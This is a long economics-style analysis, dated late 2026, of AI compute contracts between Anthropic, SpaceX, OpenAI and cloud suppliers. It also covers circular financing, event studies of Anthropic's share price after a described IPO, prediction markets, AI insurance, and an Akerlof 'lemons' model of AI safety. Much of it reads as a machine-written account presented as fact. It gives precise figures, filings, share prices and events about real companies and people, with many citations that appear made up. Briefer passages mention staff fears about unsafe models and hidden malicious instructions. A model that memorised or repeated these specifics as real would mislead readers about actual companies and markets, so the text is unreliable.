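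The contract then grew quickly. In September, Reuters reported a ceiling of $84.5 billion, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. In October, Anthropic told investors that it could spend up to $120.5 billion. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. Either side can still give 90 days' notice, but not before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

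### How much of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from Anthropic

SpaceX's AI segment, which the company now calls Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, gives $2.56 billion for the quarter before. At the rate in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would have paid

3 × $1.25 billion = $3.75 billion

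or about half of the third-quarter total.

Anthropic seems to have paid considerably more. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5 percent of the whole company's revenue of $14.58 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified this customer as Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, reports. That gives

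0.345 × $14.58 billion ≈ $5.03 billion

which is two thirds of the AI segment's revenue, or $1.68 billion a month. The monthly figure lies between the June rate and the October one, as it should if SpaceX was adding capacity during the quarter.

Two other figures fit this identification. Customer B supplied 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The contract's reduced fee for May and June would explain why this is less than the $2.5 billion that two months at the full rate would have cost. Anthropic also told investors that it had spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, almost exactly what SpaceX received from Customer B. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes the match but does not call it proof, because neither company names the other.

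Without Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business looks much smaller:

| Source of SpaceX's AI revenue, Q3 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer B, probably Anthropic | $5.03bn |
| Advertising | $0.54bn |
| Reflection AI, a start-up that rents capacity | up to $0.45bn |
| Everything else | at least $1.5bn |

The advertising figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX's AI segment includes the social network X. The Reflection figure assumes the start-up paid its full monthly fee from July.

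The last row includes both Grok and Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX has since acquired. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported in May that SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, so Cursor may well account for a large part of the row. The row would also include any early payments from Google. The Straits Times dates the start of Google's monthly fee to October 2025, but the stated total of about $30 billion fits only a start in October 2026, after the quarter ended.

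Grok therefore earned at most about $2 billion in the quarter, and probably far less. Anthropic's payments account for about 70 percent of the AI segment's growth between the second and third quarters. SpaceX also lists greater adoption of Grok among the reasons for its growth, and SpaceXAI gained business customers in October. At the December rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the whole segment earned in the third quarter, so SpaceX could report record AI revenue without selling any more Grok subscriptions.

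Analysts at PitchBook, a financial data firm, drew a harsher conclusion in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, arguing that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would allow to rent the servers that train it. The argument is good but incomplete. SpaceX would presumably have kept the chips if it had expected Grok to earn more than $3,850 a month from each. But SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time, so it had not given up on its own models, and it may have built more capacity than it needed yet.

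PitchBook's claim that the rent repays SpaceX's investment in under a month is much weaker. It is based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt. The first Colossus data center has about 730 chips per megawatt, so this comes to about $3,700 per chip. A chip costs far more than that, so the estimate must leave out the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 325,000 chips would cost nearly $10 billion, or about eight months of rent at the June rate.

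### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure came to about $895.4 billion in its filing of November 2. The three biggest cloud companies account for 31 percent of this (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The table adds figures from Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and from Parekh (2026, *AI*), who used an earlier draft of the filing.

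| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
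| Partners who build data centers for Anthropic | $125.2bn | Five-year leases | |
| Broadcom (draft figure) | over $160bn | | |
| Nscale and Lambda (draft figure) | up to $86bn | | Some capacity depends on financing or a site |

The rows may overlap, since some of the Broadcom chips may go into the leased data centers. The total also depends heavily on what is included. Forlini and Mowshowitz both read Anthropic's October filing, but Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion.

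The Google and Amazon contracts are the firmest because Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less than the minimum. Spread evenly over their terms, the minimums come to $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Google may also supply more of its own chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

Anthropic is bound to pay, in total, only about a fifth to a quarter of the SpaceX contract's headline value of $120.5 billion. It had probably paid about $6.5 billion by the end of September. If it gave notice as early as possible, it could leave one agreement in early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Until then it would owe another $16 billion to $25 billion, depending on how the fee rises in the autumn and how it is divided between the agreements.

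About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion can be terminated or depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a supplier's ability to borrow. Cape Fear Advisors give several examples. A deal with the chipmaker AMD depends on agreement about prices and financing. Nscale, a data center company, has promised only its best efforts to find the money for its part. Lambda, another data center company, must secure a lease on a building, or $34.9 billion of its contract lapses. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. That is less than two months of SpaceX's full fee, so the $213.8 billion can't include the whole SpaceX contract. The sum Anthropic could avoid paying may therefore be well above $213.8 billion.

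Some announcements involve no commitment. When Anthropic signed a deal with SpaceX in May, it also "expressed interest" in several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit, according to a SpaceX blog post quoted by Axios.

### What OpenAI has promised to pay

OpenAI has not published a comparable table. Its commitments total about $750 billion, including $688 billion from the three largest contracts with announced or reported prices. The terms below are those announced or reported at the time.

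| Supplier | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2025 | About $300bn over roughly five years, from 2027 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250bn of cloud services |
| Amazon | November 2025 and February 2026 | $38bn over seven years, then $100bn more over eight |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | Letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of systems |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts of chips, in stages |
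| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029 |
| Google | 2025 | Cloud capacity, price not announced |

Putting a dollar value on the gigawatts in the chip deals and adding it to the cloud contracts could count the same spending twice. A chip that Nvidia or AMD makes for OpenAI may sit in a data center that Oracle runs, in which case OpenAI pays for it through Oracle.

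The investment a company finally makes can be much smaller than the one in its letter of intent. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as new data centers opened. The two companies never signed a binding contract for that amount. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead, as part of an ordinary funding round.

Anthropic's commitments have mostly grown. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft was $31 billion in the draft that Parekh used and $44.9 billion in November. Rijo notes that its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week. In early September, 龙 put Anthropic's total at $517 billion, still behind OpenAI's. By November, Anthropic's total was larger than OpenAI's, unless OpenAI had signed another large deal in the meantime. Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI in revenue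 in the second quarter, so it led in sales before it led in commitments.

### When the supplier pays the customer

Many suppliers also own shares in the laboratories that buy from them. People call this circular financing because some of the money a supplier invests comes back to it as sales.

A contract between Reflection AI and SpaceX is small enough that the money can be traced. Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models, raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors that included Nvidia. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing capacity through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion. SpaceX provides that capacity with chips it bought from Nvidia, and income from customers like Reflection helps it buy more. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, points out that Nvidia is therefore both an investor in the buyer and a supplier to the seller.

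Reflection has raised money, SpaceX has gained a customer and Nvidia has sold chips, but some of the same dollars are behind all three announcements. Adding the announcements up as signs of demand counts those dollars three times, and none of that money has to come from people who use Reflection's models. The $2 billion would cover about 13 months of rent if Reflection spent it on nothing else. After that, Reflection would need paying customers or new investors.

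Critics worry that the whole industry works like this. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent new phone companies the money to buy it, and sales looked excellent until those companies went bankrupt. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argues that the AI boom can last only if businesses outside technology eventually pay for AI. SpaceX's filing doesn't show how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. EconoTimes also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030, compared with at most $3.6 trillion of AI-related revenue.

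Nvidia replied to such criticism in a November 2025 memo to analysts, saying that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it invested in earned their money mainly from outside customers. SpaceX's answer to the SEC contains a similar argument, since a supplier that can easily find another tenant doesn't need to finance the one it has. Both companies have an interest in saying this, but outsiders can partly check it by looking at whether a laboratory pays its suppliers from sales or from investors' money.

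Anthropic has so far paid for its computing mostly from sales. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It has therefore spent only about $10 billion more than it has earned since it was founded, roughly what it spent on compute in the third quarter alone. Many of its customers are start-ups funded by venture capital, so some of the money still comes from investors, but few of these investors sell chips.

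OpenAI is more exposed to the criticism because its operating losses are so large that it needs investors' money to cover much of its spending. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from Amazon. The investment could pay for half of the purchase. AMD went further and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. This is in effect a discount on the chips that grows if investors like the deal.

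Anthropic may come to depend more on its suppliers too. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are each a supplier, shareholder, customer and competitor of Anthropic, which warns that they could put their own need for compute first. But their shares give them little formal control, because Anthropic issues its strategic business partners mainly Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them.

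### What a deal is evidence of

The most informative deal is probably Anthropic's purchase of short-term compute in the third quarter. It paid extra for this compute, and its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. A company that pays extra for short-term compute must need the chips now. But it may need them for training as well as for customers, so even this purchase is an imperfect measure of demand.

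Long contracts reveal more about expectations and access to capital. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Suppliers accept such promises partly because Anthropic has nearly twice that amount in cash and short-term investments. Both the suppliers and Anthropic could still be wrong about the company's future sales.

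Compute is a poor guide to the quality of a product. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on its AI segment in a single quarter, yet a Reuters story, carried by KSL as *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, describes Grok as overshadowed by its rivals and the AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's. SpaceX's decision to rent chips to Anthropic is more revealing than how many chips it had, because it moved capacity from a developer with too few customers to one with too many. The rental market relieves some of the shortage that keeps customers from the product they prefer, but the chips are expensive to rent, and SpaceX can take them back at three months' notice once the initial terms end.

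These contracts give outsiders no reason to think one laboratory is safer than another. Their disclosed terms cover price, capacity, dates and termination, and a cloud company earns the same rent whether or not the model on its chips is safe. Musk's willingness to supply Anthropic was not an endorsement. International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) quotes his public criticism of Claude in its title.

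The firm contracts make caution more expensive. If Anthropic held back a model because of a safety problem, it would still owe Google and Amazon an average of at least $27.5 billion a year.

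## What do investors' prices reveal about capability and safety?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on how large investors expect those profits to be. If a laboratory's next model looks better than its rivals', investors may expect more customers, and the price can rise long before the revenue arrives. Share prices could therefore reveal capability earlier than sales do. They are a much worse guide to safety, because most of the harm an unsafe model could do would fall on people who don't own the shares.

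There are also few prices to study. Among the leading American laboratories, only Anthropic has shares whose price depends almost entirely on AI models, and these began trading on November 19, 2026. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX also has a rocket business. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

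### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to measure how much a piece of news changed a share price. They first work out how the share usually moves with the wider market, typically from several months of daily prices:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily gain when the market stands still, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a β of 2 usually falls 2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. The estimated effect of the news is the difference between what happened and what the market's movement predicts:

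abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

An abnormal return means little unless it is large compared with the share's ordinary daily swings. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation of abnormal returns on days without news. A result above 2 or below −2 occurs by chance on roughly one day in twenty.

An event study captures only the effect of news that surprises investors. In October, when the press reported Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, prediction markets implied that the company's value had fallen by only about 4 percent. Mowshowitz explains that traders already knew its models had gone through a bad period. If so, most of the fall in Anthropic's value came earlier, as users grew disappointed, and an event study of the revenue news would not capture it.

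### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO). The $81.3 billion it raised broke SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion. Trading opened at $111.50, and the price briefly reached $115.

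The table combines closing prices and daily changes from several news reports. Prices marked "about" are estimates from the reported percentages.

| Date | Closing price | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | News around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 19 | just over $97 | +17% on the IPO price | | First day of trading |
| Nov 20 | about $84 | −13% | | |
| Nov 23 | about $87.60 | about +4% | +6.5% | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive |
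| Nov 24 | $81.91 | −6.5% | −1.5% | Report on staff fears; AI shares fall |
| Nov 25 | about $82 | slightly up | | |
| Nov 27 | about $91 | +11% | | Entry to an MSCI index approaches |
| Nov 30 | about $106 | +15.9% | +1.45% | Reports of an encryption discovery |
| Dec 3 | $121.04 | | | Nasdaq announces entry to the Nasdaq-100 |

Reports of Anthropic's total value are easy to misread because they seem to use different share counts. Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) values it at $1.58 trillion on December 3. The second value is only 5 percent higher, although the share price had risen by 46 percent. The first value implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion. The larger count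 probably includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees. On that count, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion on December 3.

The first-day gain is weak evidence that investors had discovered something about Claude, because banks usually price an IPO below where they expect the shares to trade, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) notes. Pejic considers the sequence of jump, slump and recovery typical of technology IPOs since 1980. The slump is weak evidence too. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, reports that among the very largest listings only Facebook fell below its IPO price faster, in 2012. Yet Facebook's owner, Meta, is now worth slightly more than Anthropic.

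Early prices are also volatile because few shares are traded. The shares sold in the IPO are about 7 percent of the total, and most other owners cannot sell yet. Up to 303 million more shares become eligible for sale on December 15, which could increase the tradable supply by almost a third.

### The encryption rally

Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 on November 25 to over $110 on December 1. The largest daily gain came on November 30, when they rose 15.86 percent and the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic had traded for too few days to estimate α and β, so any calculation has to assume them. With an α of 0 and a β of 1, the abnormal return was

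15.86 − 1 × 1.45 ≈ 14.4 percent

or about $170 billion of market value. With a β of 2 it was still 13 percent, so the market as a whole explains very little of the rise.

The news that does explain it is much harder to identify. Reuters reported that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, after days of rumors that an AI laboratory had found a way to break widely used codes. Pejic credits news that its models "might have broken some quantum-encryption standards" and the company's entry into an MSCI share index.

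The published result was narrower than the rumors. It is a faster method for solving certain problems in lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The method requires a quantum computer. In its initial assessment, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

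If investors had been buying Anthropic shares because they thought cryptographic standards were broken, the price should have fallen once they learned otherwise, but it kept rising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports a peak of $123.18 on December 3, as US agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. A sensible explanation is that a model that can find new results in cryptography is probably good at other difficult research, whether or not the standards survive. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, offers the less flattering explanation that publicity alone was enough to raise the price.

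Joining the index could have raised the price without any news about the models, because funds that copy an index must buy the shares added to it. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 will need about $4.6 billion of Anthropic's shares. That is only 0.3 percent of the company's value, but nearly 4 percent of the value of the shares sold in the IPO. Funds that track MSCI had to buy at the end of November, which fits the timing of the rally. But such buying doesn't guarantee a gain. SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100.

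Several banks also began recommending the shares that week, with price targets as high as $135. An event study can't separate the effects of an encryption discovery, an index entry and analysts' reports on one day's return, so the $170 billion is at most a loose upper limit on what investors thought the discovery was worth.

### Did the price react to the staff's fears?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published at 5:45 a.m. New York time on November 24, described staff concerns about both companies' strongest models. Within 90 minutes, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares had dropped below $83 in early trading, at least 5 percent under the previous close. They fell as low as $75.61 during the day and closed at $81.91.

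The timing fits a reaction to the article, but other AI companies fell as well. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) gives the day's returns, and the choice of benchmark decides whether Anthropic did badly or well:

| Benchmark on November 24 | Its return | Anthropic's return minus the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −6.0 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.5% | −5.0 points |
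| Technology shares in the S&P 500 | nearly −3% | about −3.5 points |
| Nvidia | −5.9% | −0.6 points |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | nearly −12% | about +5.5 points |

Even the 5-point shortfall against the Nasdaq was less than half of one standard deviation of Anthropic's daily returns, which was about 11 percentage points over the other five trading days between November 20 and November 30. Five days are far too few for a proper estimate, but they are enough to show that a 5-point move was ordinary for these shares.

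Investors had other reasons to sell. Xinhua quotes a strategist who blamed worries about data center spending and inflation. A filing late on Monday showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sold about $280 million of shares. That should have mattered little. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) explains that he sold the shares to the underwriters as part of the IPO, and the amount works out to $83 a share. Inquisitr wrote that afternoon that the cause of the fall was not immediately clear.

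The article could have raised or lowered expected profits. A report that a laboratory has much stronger models is good news for investors, and a report that it may never sell them is bad news. The two could cancel out even if every investor read the article and believed it. The later rally doesn't show that investors dismissed the concerns, but there is no sign in the price that they counted them as a large cost.

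A public error seems to have moved a share price in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot included a false answer about a space telescope. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8 percent on a day when the Nasdaq fell by less than 2 percent. The error harmed nobody, and investors probably reacted to it as a problem of capability, a sign that Google was behind Microsoft, which had presented its own chatbot the day before.

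### DeepSeek, Nvidia and SpaceX

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, connects the loss to R1, a cheap open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek had released a week earlier. R1 ranked second among the 105 models that Epoch AI was tracking. Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent and the Nasdaq by about 3 percent, so Nvidia's abnormal return was about −14 percent assuming a β of 1 and −11 percent assuming a β of 2, both far outside its normal daily range.

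The crash is better evidence that capability news moves prices than anything in Anthropic's first two weeks, but it is indirect. DeepSeek had no publicly traded shares, so its success showed up as a fall in a chipmaker's share price. Investors feared that if a strong model could be so cheap, laboratories would need fewer chips. Anyone could download and test R1 a week before the crash, yet the price moved only when the model became headline news. That delay counts against the view that prices absorb information at once.

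The fear about chips turned out to be wrong, at least for the next two years. Nvidia's value passed $5 trillion later in 2025, and laboratories have since signed the enormous computing contracts that now dominate their spending. The related fear that open models would leave closed ones with no customers willing to pay more also looks mostly wrong so far. Nicolas cites OpenRouter figures for October 2026 showing that open models handled about 70 percent of paid tokens, but 72 percent of the money went to closed models. A closed-model token cost 6.2 times as much as an open one, up from 4.3 times in January. Investors seem to have misjudged what R1 meant for profits, though they were right that it was important.

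Some large share price changes have no connection to a company's products. On November 23, 2026, Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent because its board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, although its chips had not changed since the previous trading day.

SpaceX's shares fell after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. Kharazian links the fall to Elon Musk's relationship with the Trump administration and suspects that investors overreacted, because business adoption of SpaceXAI's products was rising quickly. The adoption figures are a good reason not to treat the fall as investors' judgment of Grok, but a weaker reason to think the price was wrong. SpaceX depends heavily on government contracts for its rockets, and a less friendly Congress could reduce its profits even if Grok became much more popular.

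### Bets on the best model

Prices in prediction markets reflect traders' views of capability more directly. On Polymarket, a betting site, traders can buy contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. A contract pays $1 if the named company wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 72 cents implies a chance of about 72 percent.

In the prediction markets that ran in 2025, the winner was the company with the highest text score on Arena, a ranking by popular vote, at a fixed time on the last day. Alphabetical order broke ties. Traders were predicting Arena's ranking, so their prices reflected its weaknesses, including voters' preference for pleasant answers.

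A confident price can also reflect a trivial lead. Suppose that one model is truly 5 points better than another on Arena's scale and that each published score has a standard error of 6 points. The chance that the better model finishes ahead is

Φ(5 / √(6² + 6²)) ≈ 72 percent

where Φ is the normal distribution function. But a 5-point lead means that voters prefer its answers only about 51 percent of the time. A reader who took the 72 cents as a measure of quality would greatly overestimate the difference. These prices are more useful for predicting releases, since they should rise when traders expect a company to launch a strong model before the deadline.

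A trader with a large enough bet might also find it worthwhile to arrange the few hundred fake votes that could change which model ranks first on Arena.

The same kind of market would be difficult to run for the safest model, because no comparable ranking exists to settle it. Traders could bet on whether a developer will disclose a serious incident by a certain date, but a developer would appear safer if it looked less hard for incidents or did not disclose them.

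### Why investors may leave out most of the harm

Suppose a company worth $1.58 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. The shareholders have limited liability, which means that they can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Their expected loss is therefore at most

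0.001 × $1.58 trillion = $1.58 billion a year

Suppose that a safeguard costing $3 billion a year would remove the risk entirely. It would save the world far more than it cost, but it would lower the company's value. A well-informed investor who cared only about this investment would prefer the company to go without the safeguard, and the share price could rise on news that the company had decided against it. As with customers, better information alone would not solve this problem.

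Prices cannot reflect the most extreme risks, even in principle. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A trader who expected such a disaster would have no financial reason to bet against the shares, because they could not use the winnings.

Large index funds have more reason to care, because they own most of the companies that a disaster would damage. They usually can't sell a share that is in their index, so they would have to use their votes. Those votes count for little at Anthropic, where Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. This protects the founders from shareholder pressure to spend either less or more on safety. Investors also can't easily threaten to withhold money from a company that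 has just raised $107 billion.

Some commentary attributes part of Anthropic's rally to safety. CFi.CN claims that Amodei's new safety framework eased some investors' concerns, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) notes that the shares were climbing on December 1 as Amodei again called for AI companies to pace the development of new models. CFi.CN offers no evidence that the framework affected the shares, and other news that week could also have moved them. A slowdown might also appeal to investors who don't care about safety. Anthropic spends far more on computing for future models than on serving its customers, so an agreement that slowed every laboratory could save it a lot of money.

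### Lawsuits, regulation and insurance

Courts and governments can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for shareholders. Anthropic has enough cash to pay the victims of a $5 billion accident, so if they could sue successfully, investors would have reason to care about the risk. Liability should therefore work reasonably well for moderate harms that victims can trace to a particular model, but it works badly when the damage exceeds the company's value or when nobody can prove which model a criminal used.

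Regulation can cost a developer money even without a fine. The government order that kept Fable 5 off the market until July cost Anthropic sales of its best model. Political risk is also growing. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, and Stan reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Investors who expect stricter rules should already be paying less for shares in a developer that is likely to break them. Outsiders cannot measure that discount, because the share price also reflects everything else investors expect.

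An insurance premium would isolate the risk much better than investors' prices do. An insurer that expects a 1 percent chance of a $100 million claim needs to charge at least $1 million, and it could charge half as much for a model it tested and found half as risky. The insurer has a reason to test carefully because it loses money if it is wrong. Customers would then have a price for at least some kinds of safety.

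Insurers have so far been reluctant to offer a price for covering the largest AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, began offering clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

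AI failures are hard to insure because many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. The expected total loss is $100 million. If the failures are independent, the total will almost certainly be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can set a premium with confidence. If a shared flaw would make every firm's agent fail at once, the expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. It might refuse that business even if it knew the probability exactly, so excluding AI from a policy doesn't prove that insurers consider AI especially dangerous.

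Insurers are more willing to cover ordinary mistakes. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots through a start-up called Armilla. It assesses a model before insuring it and pays if the model's performance later deteriorates. Premiums for such policies could eventually help buyers compare the reliability of different products. They would reveal much less about the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control, because the possible damage far exceeds what any policy would pay.

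## Can buyers tell which developer is safer?

Few insurers will price the largest AI risks, so buyers have to judge for themselves how safe a product is. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to explain what can happen when they can't. Only the sellers know which cars are bad, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car, and the owners of good cars refuse it.

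### Why a safer seller might leave

Imagine two AI agents that do the same work. The safer one costs its developer 80 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer. The less safe one costs 30 and is worth 50, because it sometimes leaks files. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, and each sale would create a gain of 20 for the buyer and seller to share. Buyers who can't tell them apart and expect an even mix will pay at most

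0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75

At that price the safer developer loses at least 5 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Buyers then realize that only the less safe agent remains, and will pay at most 50.

If buyers cannot tell which agents are safe but think that a share q of them is, they will pay up to 50 + 50q. This covers the safer developer's cost of 80 once q reaches 0.6, so safer agents can still be sold if most developers are careful.

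Careful AI developers have not left the market. Anthropic gets the best marks for safety from outside reviewers and also has the highest revenue. Buyers pay mostly for capability, which they can observe, and a developer can stay in business by spending on the kinds of safety that customers notice and saving on the others. Applied to AI, Akerlof's argument therefore suggests that developers are more likely to neglect particular safeguards than careful companies are to disappear.

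### Reputation, warranties, certificates and costly signals

Economists have proposed several remedies for Akerlof's problem. The simplest is reputation. Suppose the safer developer charges 90 a year and earns 10 from each customer. It could secretly supply the less safe agent and earn 60, until the customer found out and left. If d is the chance each year that the customer finds out, and the interest rate is 10 percent, the two strategies are worth

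honest: 10 / 0.1 = 100

dishonest: 60 / (0.1 + d)

Honesty about safety is profitable for a developer only if d, the chance that a buyer discovers a safety problem, is above 0.5. A company may well discover within a year that its agent leaks files, but it has almost no chance of discovering that the same agent would help a terrorist. Reputation therefore protects buyers from leaks much better than it protects the public from terrorist misuse.

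A warranty can help buyers identify the safer developer if it costs a careless seller more than a careful one. Suppose a developer promises to pay 200 whenever its agent leaks a customer's data, which happens to 5 percent of customers with the safer agent and 40 percent with the less safe one. The promise costs the safer developer 10 per customer, raising its total cost from 80 to 90. It costs the less safe developer 80 per customer, raising its total cost from 30 to 110. At a price of 100, only the safer developer can offer the warranty and make a profit.

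The leading developers all make similar promises to cover copyright claims against some business customers, so these promises don't help a buyer choose between them. Their standard contracts usually limit what they pay for other failures. A warranty also pays only the customer, not other victims such as a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model's help.

Certification lets one expert inspect a product on behalf of many buyers. Accounting firms already do this for data security, and customers can ask to see their reports. Catastrophic risk is harder to certify because experts haven't agreed on what an inspector should check. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although no standards exist yet. This creates a familiar problem, since the auditor depends on the company it audits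 for income. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better.

Finally, a developer can signal safety by doing something that a less safe rival would lose too much by copying. A published pledge is a weak signal because it is easy to make and to withdraw. Opening internal records to outsiders is a stronger one, since a developer with serious problems to hide has more to lose. A developer can also turn down business and lose the revenue. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in February 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. This is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money to keep its rules on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but not that it can control its next model.

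### Harm to people outside the sale

Now suppose buyers can tell the two agents apart perfectly, but the less safe one also causes harm of 40 to outsiders, perhaps by helping criminals break into other companies.

| | Safer agent | Less safe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of supply | 80 | 30 |
| Gain shared by buyer and seller | 20 | 20 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0 | 40 |
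| Total gain | 20 | −20 |

The two agents produce the same total gain for buyers and sellers, so if the cost of the less safe agent fell from 30 to 29, its developer could win every customer, even though each sale would leave the world 19 worse off. If the developer had to pay for the harm to outsiders, its cost per sale would rise to about 70 and it would stop selling the agent, which buyers value at only 50. Better information could bring the safer seller back into Akerlof's market, but it wouldn't protect these outsiders.

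### Who can check which kind of safety

| Property | Who can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hidden malicious instructions | Buyers, partly | Attackers invent new tricks |
| Data protection | Buyers, partly | The data sits on someone else's servers |
| Effects on vulnerable users | Researchers, slowly | Serious harm is rare, and developers hold the conversations |
| Safeguards against catastrophic misuse | A few specialists, for released models | A failed test attack doesn't rule out a successful real one |
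| Control over the developer's own models | Almost nobody outside | The evidence is inside the company |

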